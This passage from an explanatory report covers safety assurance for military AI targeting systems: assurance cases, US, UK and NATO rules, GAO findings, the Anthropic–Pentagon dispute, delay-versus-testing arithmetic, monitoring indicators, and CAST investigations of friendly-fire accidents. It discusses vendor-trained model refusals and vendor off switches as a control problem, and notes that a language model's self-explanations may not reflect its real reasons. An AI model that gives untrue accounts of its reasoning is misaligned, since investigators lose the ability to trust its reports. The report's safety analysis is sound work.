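- **How the team will respond:** Test 500 harvest images by 15 June, and suspend SC-1 if the false-alarm rate exceeds 2.5 per cent.

Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep a record of the defeaters they reject and why, because a later reviewer may find that a reason no longer holds. They have tried the cards on only two case studies and have not yet tested them with users. A team could also fill hundreds of cards with trivial doubts and repeat the Nimrod problem, so the brigade should write cards only for doubts that could change the decision.

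Cases also go out of date. The RAF flew its Nimrods harder from the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement, but safety cases for old aircraft often described the original design and ignored the aircraft's age. The brigade should reopen its case whenever the model, terrain, staffing or enemy's tactics change. The analysts should be able to read the case and add to it. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written in-house. Writing the whole case in-house is harder for AI because the vendor knows things about the model that the ministry does not, but the ministry can still write the argument itself and use the vendor's material as evidence.

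In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). The military's current manual on air safety cases, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, uses Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls. This is evidence that the lesson was added to official guidance, but not that safety cases have become more honest.

### Questions for a reviewer

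- Which version, place, period and number of staff does the top claim cover, and do they match the planned use?
- Who decided what "acceptable" means, and did they decide before they saw the test results?
- Can you trace each of the worst hazards to a claim, and each claim to evidence that you can examine yourself?
- What is the strongest doubt about each sub-claim, who raised it, and why did the team accept or reject it?
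- If every measured rate were at the bad end of its margin of error, would the top claim still be true?
- What has the vendor withheld, and who has accepted the resulting risk in writing?
- Did the people who operate the system help to write the case, and do they recognise their own work in it?
- Which changes would cancel each sub-claim, and who would notice them?
- Has the team changed the design, restricted the use or delayed the system because of anything it found while writing the case?
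- What result would have led the ministry to reject the system?

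## What governments require and how far it is done

The ministry that judges the brigade's assurance case must also follow rules, but ministries write most of these rules themselves, and few are laws. The American rules range from a presidential memorandum that every national security agency must follow to a risk guide that is optional for project teams.

### What binds and what only advises in the United States

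| Document | Who has to follow it | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts of Congress | The whole government | Congress |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | The armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security agencies | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (January 2023) | The Department of Defense | The department's leaders |
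| AI strategy (January 2026) | The Department of Defense | The defense secretary |
| Responsible AI tenets (May 2021) | Nobody strictly, though the department's leaders asked for them | The department's leaders |
| Defense AI Guide on Risk (2023) | Nobody | Each team decides whether to use it |

The treaties on the law of war apply regardless of these documents. The safety standard MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor once the department writes it into the contract. Some narrower instructions are also strict. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes one from September 2026 that requires developers to treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and review it as rigorously as code written by people.

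President Trump's memorandum includes the usual clause that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. A farmer whose tractor the brigade has shelled therefore cannot sue under it, and enforcement depends on superiors, auditors and Congress.

### The review of autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, and the directive contains no test for what is appropriate.

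An autonomous weapon normally has to pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, it needs the approval of the department's heads of policy and research and of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research. The project must show, among other things, that:

- the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
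- it completes an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator for further input
- trained operators get clear feedback on its status and can switch it off.

If machine learning later changes how the weapon behaves, the project has to test it again. Some weapons are exempt from the review, such as an operator-supervised ship's gun that defends the crew against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive all but the legal part of the review for an urgent military need.

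The brigade's system would not need the review. The commander selects every target, so the gun is at most semi-autonomous, even if the commander approves every nomination within ten seconds. MIL-STD-882E's software table has the same weakness, because it also gives credit for a person's presence without measuring what that person catches. The review would apply if the classifier sent its nominations straight to the gun. It would also apply to an American drone like those at Zaporizhzhia, if their software did choose the final target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and calls for updating the definitions.

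Trump ordered the department to revise the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, though one may exist. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the military approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and states that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current AI.

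The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may learn of a revision before the public does. The department is also setting up a headquarters for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations. A team starting a project now should work to the 2023 text and check before each review whether a new one has replaced it.

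### The Responsible AI tenets and the risk guide

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, covering governance, soldiers' trust in the systems, the product life cycle, checking requirements, cooperation with partners, and training. In 2022 officials divided this work into 64 "lines of effort".

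The tenets have less authority than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led GAO's review of them, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that they came in a memo rather than a department instruction.

The US Department of Defense released the Defense AI Guide on Risk in 2023 as part of a toolkit. Teams can use it to think through social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks. These categories are reasonable prompts for listing losses, but they do not lead a team to examine who commands whom, so the guide cannot replace a hazard analysis.

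### The push for speed in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the department's priorities. It calls for the department to adopt the newest frontier models within 30 days of public release, and it creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. According to GAO, the strategy also redefined Responsible AI to mean using models free from vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

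The 30-day rule applies to frontier models such as those behind chatbots. It would not cover the brigade's classifier, which a vendor builds to order, but it could cover a language model that summarises reports for the commander. The rule allows testing if it takes no more than a month or continues after soldiers start using the model.

The waiver power could affect safety more. Directive 3000.09, MIL-STD-882E and most testing policies are non-statutory, so on a plain reading the board could waive much of what they require, but it could not waive the law of war or an act of Congress. The department does not appear to publish the board's decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a project met a requirement or had it waived. A reviewer inside the department should ask for every waiver in writing and add it to the assurance case as an unresolved doubt.

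The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance seems to include a framework that banned certain uses and set minimum precautions, such as risk assessment, realistic testing and continued monitoring, for high-impact ones.

In the new memorandum, Trump requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to the idea of control in STAMP. By this definition the brigade's system is only partly controllable, because nobody can confirm what its strikes hit. The memorandum sets no level of performance for any of the four qualities. It leaves the details to later documents, including a governance policy due by 3 September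 2026 and standard testing methods due by 3 October. A further annex is classified.

Reactions to the memorandum reflected different fears. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses its promises about civil liberties as lip service. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that its policies will become contract requirements. Both could be right. The precautions of 2024 might return through the governance policy or through contracts, but until then projects have a list of desired qualities with no minimum standard for any of them.

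### What GAO found

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its findings on how far the department had put Responsible AI into practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO surveyed ten components, such as services and agencies, on ten selected use cases. There were 378 use cases in all, so the results cannot support percentages for the whole department. The answers are officials' own accounts, and some projects were at an early stage.

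Most of the officials reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. An early project may not have settled this yet, but an official who doesn't know has probably not written a requirement for it. Feedback is much easier to design in at the start than to add later.

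Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, so those teams had at least looked for them. This is the most ambiguous result in the survey, because the other four teams may have harmless projects or may not have looked for risks.

Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's own plan remained incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after officials drew them up. Each line counts equally in that total, although appointing someone to lead the work is far easier than building a way to test it.

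In February 2026, the division that guides the work had three staff for 378 use cases. Its other seven posts were vacant, and officials did not expect to fill them during a reorganisation. The services and agencies do most of the work themselves, but they need a forum for settling problems, and the council meant to provide one did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components described difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. Also in August 2025, the department moved its chief AI office below the head of research and engineering, so the office no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary, who can overrule an armed service.

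GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and act on staffing. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October. All this is good evidence that central oversight is thin, but it does not show whether any of the ten systems is dangerous, because GAO surveyed officials and did not test the systems.

### The United Kingdom's directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI in all parts of defence, from office software to weapons. Teams inside the ministry must follow it, although it is policy and not an act of Parliament. It builds on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability.

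Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI follows the principles. Each project team must assess the ethical risks and keep the assessment up to date. The higher the risk, the more senior the person who must approve the work. The officer does not replace the people ordinarily responsible for a project's safety, security and legal compliance.

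The evidence has to cover the system's whole life. For the brigade, a British team would need to record:

- what the classifier is for, where the brigade may use it, and who is responsible for each decision
- where the training images came from and whether they suit the terrain
- how independent people tested the model and the complete system
- what the analysts and the commander understand about its limits
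- how the team will detect a fall in performance, and who will then act.

JSP 936 applies even to AI that only advises, so a British version of the brigade's system would face scrutiny that its American counterpart can avoid under Directive 3000.09. But because the policy is so broad, a senior officer with hundreds of projects may have little time for each. Britain has no obvious equivalent of GAO's survey, so it is hard to know whether teams gather this evidence or just complete the forms.

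Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires Britain to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its defence department reviews new weapons under its own policy.

### NATO, France and the UN talks

NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles are a political commitment, and each ally applies them through its own rules. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so officers from several countries can now look at the same screen while their national rules require different checks.

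France sets a clearer limit on autonomous weapons than the United States does. In 2021, the French defence ethics committee advised that the country should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could develop partly autonomous ones under human command, and the government took the same position. This would allow the brigade's system but rule out a weapon that could change its own mission without a commander.

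The European Union's AI Act is the strictest general law on AI in Europe, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, such as targeting classifiers.

At the United Nations, a group of government experts works on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft text would ban weapons that people cannot use in accordance with the law of war and limit the others. The group's mandate led to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Decisions there need consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Even an agreement to negotiate would bind nobody until states had written and ratified a protocol. The draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would mostly exclude decision-support systems like Maven.

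### Who controls a model that soldiers depend on

The dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic over the limits on Claude was about control of a system already in use. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

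After negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with the company. It took these steps on 27 February and 3 March 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Central Command was reportedly still using Claude for targeting on 28 February, as the campaign against Iran began, which suggests that a government can ban a model faster than its armed forces can stop depending on it.

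The government argues that a company should not be able to prevent the armed forces from doing something lawful. Unlike Anthropic, commanders answer to elected leaders. A restriction in the model could also take effect in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion, quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's intentions, but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of why.

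Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its opinions, misused a national security law and avoided the normal way of cancelling a contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Seventeen former national security officials who support the company point out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. They also warn that companies will avoid building safeguards if doing so can get them blacklisted.

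Two court rulings are now in force. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the government's actions unlawful, finding that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The department may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

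In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged from the court's record since 2018 that it would probably agree to the request (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

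Trump's June memorandum deals with the same problem for every supplier. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.

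The rule clearly forbids a remote off switch that the vendor controls. It is less clear whether the rule forbids a refusal that the vendor trained into the model and disclosed before the sale. For a hazard analysis, disclosure matters more than whether the rule forbids the refusal, because analysts can plan only for restrictions they know about. If they know that a language model declines certain requests, they can write an unsafe control action for it, such as "the model withholds a report of a rocket launcher when the launcher is preparing to fire", and choose another model for that task.

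Taking away the vendor's switch also removes a possible safeguard. If the vendor discovered that version 5 of the classifier labels ambulances as launchers, it might know this days before the brigade did, yet be unable to stop the model. The analysts would need to add a requirement: *the vendor must report a dangerous fault to the ministry within one hour, and an official on duty must be able to suspend the affected version in every unit.* This command could also leave units exposed to attack, so the team would have to analyse it in the same way as the commander's "suspend" command.

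### Delay as a risk, and the charge of weaker thresholds

Hegseth said in January 2026 that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". His 28 September memo on drone defences sets procedures based on this view. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.

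A sound safety argument supports this. In the brigade's analysis, leaving an enemy launcher free to fire is a hazard (H-3), and a late delivery can cause it, just as a bad classifier can. Repeating a review that another service has already done well also takes engineers' time for little benefit. Defences against drones are a favourable case, because operators can often see quickly whether a drone has come down, and the target usually has nobody on board.

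The rule on repeated reviews depends on someone noticing what has changed. The brigade's move from farmland to forest creates a great deal of new risk without changing any hardware or software. Also, if only those who refuse had to sign, approval would be the easier choice, so approvers should also have to sign for the risks of going ahead.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, make the opposite case in *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025). A risk threshold is the amount of risk that a society is willing to bear. During the Cold War, engineers and governments developed such thresholds for nuclear and other dangerous systems, and defence projects had to provide evidence that they met them. Equivalent thresholds for AI have not been set through any government process. Khlaaf and Myers West argue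 that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, influenced by talk of an arms race and by speculative catastrophes, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, such as tests of "alignment". In their view, this allows foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Claude) to enter military use on weaker evidence than earlier systems needed.

The number of trials needed to support an "improbable" rating under MIL-STD-882E supports them, because a month of the brigade's trials would provide only a thousandth of that number.

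History gives less support to Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. With the Atlas missiles and the Nimrod, practice fell far below the written thresholds, and MIL-STD-882E has always let a sufficiently senior official accept a high risk. Older thresholds also dealt mainly with accidents, such as an unintended explosion. They did not limit how often human analysts could pick the wrong target, and armed forces have published little about how often that happened. Khlaaf and Myers West argue convincingly that departments now ask for less proof before use, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether AI targeting kills more civilians than the methods it replaces.

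A calculation with invented figures shows when each side is right. The brigade approves 20 wrong targets a day, and the vendor offers an update that should cut this to 10. A full test takes ten days and would reveal a bad version. If the update is good, waiting for the test results in 100 avoidable wrong approvals. If it is bad and the brigade installs it untested, wrong approvals rise to 98 a day, 78 more than now, until somebody notices.

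| Time to notice a bad update | Extra wrong approvals if it is bad | Skipping the test pays only if the chance of a bad update is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 156 | 39% |
| 10 days | 780 | 11% |
| 30 days | 2,340 | 4% |

The last column gives the chance of a worse update at which skipping the test and waiting for it have equal expected harm, which is 100 ÷ (100 + extra wrong approvals). A unit that discovers its mistakes within two days can reasonably skip the test even when there is a fairly large chance that the update is worse. The brigade seldom finds out what it hit, so it should usually wait. Anyone who argues that delay is risky should therefore be able to say how soon the unit would notice that the new version was worse.

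### Whether any rule requires systems-theoretic analysis

No public American, British or NATO rule appears to require STPA or any other systems-theoretic method by name. MIL-STD-882E requires hazard analyses, including analyses of functions and connected systems, but lets the project choose the technique. Even so, STPA results meet several of the official requirements.

| Requirement | Result of the analysis that helps to meet it |
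|---|---|
| Operators get clear feedback and can switch the weapon off (Directive 3000.09) | Control structure, with the feedback each controller needs |
| The weapon stops or asks for input when it cannot attack as intended (Directive 3000.09) | Unsafe control actions that involve timing, duration or place |
| The agency can monitor outcomes and correct the system (presidential memorandum) | Loss scenarios about missing feedback and commands that have no effect |
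| Named people are responsible throughout the system's life (JSP 936) | Control structure that includes the ministry and the vendor |

Freedom to choose a method has advantages, because a compulsory method can easily become paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did, and some projects need only a fault tree. But a vendor could also satisfy a general demand for hazard analysis with an FMEA of the classifier and its camera, and never consider the commander, the strike log or the move to the forest.

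A ministry can avoid both problems by specifying what the analysis must cover. The brigade's contract might require that *the hazard analysis include every person and organisation that can change, use, restrict or stop the system; the feedback each of them needs; and the ways an enemy could exploit them.* The vendor could use any method that meets the clause, but a list of component failures would not be enough.

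## Monitoring systems in service and investigating accidents

Every hazard analysis rests on assumptions about the people, terrain and enemy that a system will meet in service. Some are wrong from the start, and others become wrong during use. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking them for as long as the system is in use. A failed assumption is a leading indicator, meaning that it warns of increased risk before anyone suffers a loss.

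In the 1970s, engineers at a chemical company decided that a certain catalyst was inert. Its composition changed over the years, and it played a part in explosions at two of the company's plants. The designers of a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too. The company had the evidence, but apparently nobody compared it with the old assumption.

### From assumptions to warning signs

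An STPA provides many of the assumptions to check. Analysts assume that certain people in the control structure are on duty and receive certain feedback, and that each safeguard will work against its loss scenario. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the safety of the airspace depended partly on having two air traffic controllers on duty. The control centre had for some time been leaving one controller to work alone at night, which checking the roster would have revealed.

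For each indicator, Leveson and Thomas want teams to record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. Teams should choose the response in advance, because people tend to explain away a warning that conflicts with their goals. For the same reason, someone outside the project may need to do the checking. In GAO's survey, officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would do such monitoring.

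Some assumptions need checking only after a particular event, which the handbook calls a signpost. The brigade's signposts would include an order to move, the start of the harvest and a model update.

### Four indicators for the brigade

Suppose the brigade has four analysts and watches four indicators. All the figures are invented. "Restrict" means the commander approves only nominations that a second kind of sensor has confirmed. "Withdraw" means the commander suspends the classifier and the analysts search the imagery by eye.

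| Indicator | Normal | Restrict if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nominations rejected | 46% | It moves more than 10 points either way | Analysts also miss at least 8 of 30 planted false nominations |
| Seconds per review | About 300 | More than 10% of reviews take under 120 | More than half take under 120 |
| Share of filming over terrain missing from the training and test images | None | There is any | It exceeds half |
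| Delay before half of the day's strikes have an independent result | 2 days | It exceeds 4 days | It exceeds 10 days |

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to misread. Careful analysts reject 176 of the day's 386 nominations, or 46 per cent. That rate could fall to 31 per cent because the model has improved or because the analysts have grown careless. If a new version of the model halves the false nominations, the analysts reject 88 of 288, and about 10 wrong targets get through. If the model is unchanged but the analysts catch only 60 per cent of the false nominations, they reject 118 of 386, which is also 31 per cent, but 78 wrong targets get through.

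Planting nominations with known answers can separate the two explanations. If 30 false nominations were planted over a week, careful analysts would miss about three and careless ones about 12. With a limit of eight misses, careful analysts would reach the limit by chance in fewer than one week in 100, and careless ones would stay below it in about four weeks in 100. A rise in the rejection rate is also a warning, and the 300 decoys in the earlier example would raise that rate to about 60 per cent.

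The brigade should set a minimum time for each review, because an average can hide short ones. If analysts spend ten minutes on half the nominations and 20 seconds on the rest, the average is still above five minutes. The minimum should be the time below which the brigade's own analysts start to miss planted cases. Review time is also easy to fake, since an analyst ordered to spend five minutes can leave an image open and look away.

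Terrain is the only one of the four that the brigade can check before any mistake occurs, because the drones' flight plans show where they will film. Even a small change in terrain matters. If a tenth of the civilian objects are in forest, where the classifier flags 20 per cent of them, daily false alarms rise from 196 to 372. The brigade should therefore restrict the classifier as soon as any filming covers untested terrain. It should also treat season and weather as part of terrain, so that snow on familiar fields counts as a change.

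The longer strike results take to arrive, the more harm can build up unseen. At 20 wrong approvals a day, a two-day delay means about 40 wrong approvals before the first results arrive, and a ten-day delay means about 200. The brigade should count every strike when it calculates the delay. An average of only the strikes with results leaves out those that nobody ever confirms, which makes the feedback look faster than it is.

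A commander will ignore a limit if the brigade can't operate while obeying it, so the brigade has to hold the rehearsals without the classifier before it adopts these limits.

### How a CAST investigation works

When the warnings fail, CAST gives investigators a way to find out why. The software developer joelparkerhenderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, summarises the five steps in Leveson's handbook on the method:

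1. The investigators define the system, the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. They list the events without judging them, examine the physical equipment and write down questions.
2. They draw the control structure that existed to prevent this hazard.
3. For each controller, they establish how it contributed, what its process model was and why its actions seemed right at the time.
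4. They look for causes that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, money pressures or gradual change.
5. They recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and arrange feedback on whether the changes work.

If the project did an STPA, investigators can check whether its loss scenarios include the accident. The scenario may be missing, the safeguard against it may have failed, or the system may have changed since the analysis. If the scenario is missing, the analysis needs to be corrected as well as the system.

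The third step guards against hindsight. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to see what people should have done, but it does not explain why they did something else. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the case of an airliner that crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The airport had changed a taxiway and put up only the minimum signs. It had passed its last three federal inspections in full and believed that compliance meant safety, which helps explain a choice that now looks careless. A new manager would probably have inherited the same belief.

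Some people will object that an investigation method that doesn't assign blame excuses negligence, or even war crimes. Families and the public are still owed an answer about who was responsible, and the MIT course leaves blame to the courts. That is sensible if the legal inquiry stays separate from the safety investigation, because witnesses who fear prosecution are likely to tell a safety investigator less.

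There is little evidence about the CAST method. NRC's *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021), a trial at the US nuclear regulator, found that staff could learn it without much difficulty and recommended a larger trial. These findings do not show whether CAST prevents more accidents than other methods.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were supporting a relief operation for Kurdish refugees in a no-fly zone that the fighters patrolled. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that acts as a flying control tower, was directing both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey examined the accident in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, using the approach that became CAST, and Leveson later expanded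 the analysis.

The hazard was that a fighter would mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy and shoot at it. Nearly all the equipment worked as designed. But the fighters and helicopters used different radio frequencies, and the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The helicopters were also transmitting the identification code for Turkey instead of the one for the zone. Another electronic check showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none, which nobody has fully explained.

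The control structure ran from the Joint Chiefs of Staff through a task force in Turkey to the AWACS crew and the pilots. The Army controlled the helicopters from one Turkish base, and the Air Force controlled the other aircraft from a second base.

The lead fighter pilot misidentified the helicopters after a single pass and fired without reporting to the commander's representative on the AWACS and waiting for approval. These errors make him the obvious person to blame, but his training and what others told him also contributed to the misidentification. People had told him repeatedly that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. The AWACS controllers first reported no radar contact at that spot, then confirmed one without adding that it might be friendly. His training photographs showed helicopters from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks that made it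 resemble an Iraqi Hind. When he asked his wingman to confirm the identification, the wingman replied "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement.

The pilot may also have been in a hurry. The task force's commander thought the F-15 pilots wanted to act before some F-16s arrived and took the credit.

The helicopter pilots had reasons for what they did too. Briefers had told the task force's commander that the helicopters used the other frequency as a safety measure, because of the older radios. The helicopters had also entered the zone before the fighters had searched it. The rules normally forbade this, but the helicopter pilots flew there so often that they had an official exemption, which nobody had told the fighter pilots about.

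On the AWACS, the surveillance officer thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of the zone, while the controller for the zone thought the surveillance officer was also tracking aircraft inside it. When the helicopters flew into the mountains, the computer kept moving their tracks across the screen but dropped the "H" that marked them as helicopters.

The fourth step shows how the safeguards had become less coordinated over time. Fighter pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode for certain older aircraft, but the list left out Black Hawks. After a reorganisation in 1991, a person key to communication between the Army and the Air Force left, and nobody took over his duties. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. These complaints were effectively a leading indicator, but nothing changed.

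After the shootdown, the Black Hawks got new radios and the Air Force changed its recognition training. The analysis also supports two broader changes: making one controller clearly responsible for tracking each aircraft in the zone, and requiring whoever grants an exemption to tell everyone who relies on the rule. Official investigations identified more than 130 mistakes, but a court martial tried only the AWACS senior director and acquitted him.

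The analysis has gaps. The pilots had not switched on their cockpit tapes, and they gave evidence while under investigation for negligent homicide. Leveson also chose the case because it was so well documented, with an official report, a GAO review and two books. Outsiders rarely have this much material on a military accident.

### The Patriot fratricides

Figures from Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) add up to 25 friendly fire deaths among the 172 British and American deaths in the invasion of Iraq between 21 March and 30 April 2003. American Patriot air defence batteries caused three of the 25. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar without hurting anyone.

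A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. McCarthy (2013) later applied CAST to the Tornado case in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

The hazard was again that someone would fire on a friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew had checked that their identification switches were set correctly. As the aircraft descended, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired. The British inquiry presumed that the Tornado's identification system had a fault.

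Firing made sense given what the battery's crew knew. The track appeared to be a missile heading towards them, and they had about a minute to decide. The rules let them fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to react fast and trust the system. Much of their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not easily check the track against a wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

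Higher up, officials had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles found around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that the batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, the Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each missile. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to hit a coalition aircraft.

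The loss of the F/A-18 shows how a precaution can fail. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the batteries were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the launchers fired. In STPA terms, the officer had a flawed process model, not knowing that "ready" was also the command to fire.

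The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That helps only if they also get better information, because a crew with one minute and no second source can do little except accept the machine's label or guess that it is wrong. CAST also leads to the requirements that commanders fit the criteria to the local threat and that a battery without working communications not fire on its own except under much stricter rules.

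Neither official body used CAST, but both examined much more than the crew's actions. McCarthy records that the British inquiry covered rules of engagement, training, airspace control and the Patriot's classification criteria. A good conventional investigation can therefore find many systemic causes. CAST's main advantage is that it makes investigators look for them every time.

### What carries over to AI

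The human and organisational causes apply almost unchanged to the brigade. Its commander, like the Patriot crew, receives a machine's label with little independent evidence, and real targets are rare among harmless objects. A test report that never reaches the brigade is like an exemption that never reaches the fighter pilots.

The technical part of the investigation is different because nobody can read a neural network's weights the way the inquiry read the Patriot's written criteria and judged them too broad. But investigators can run the network again on the original image, then remove the auger or add snow to see what changes the label. They can't run such experiments on a pilot's memory. The reruns show which features affected the label, but not which training choices led the network to rely on them.

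Language models are harder to investigate because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model makes a dangerous error in 5 per cent of runs, investigators need about 60 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The third step is also weaker. A pilot can explain what he believed, but a language model's account of its own reasons is generated text that may not describe what produced the error.

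### Obstacles to investigating military AI

Investigators can do reruns only if the right records have been kept. *For every nomination, the system must store the original image, the exact model version and settings, what each screen displayed, and the time of every human action.* If each record takes 10 megabytes, the brigade's 386 nominations need less than 4 gigabytes a day. Investigating a launcher that the classifier missed takes much more storage, because the brigade must also keep the imagery that produced no nomination. For a language model, the record must include the full prompt and every document the model retrieved. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract must prohibit the vendor from deleting old versions.

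Ministries keep these records secret, sometimes for good reason, because an image can reveal a sensor's limits. They can still publish a control structure and an account of who knew what, with sensor details and locations removed. Britain published much of the Tornado inquiry's reasoning this way.

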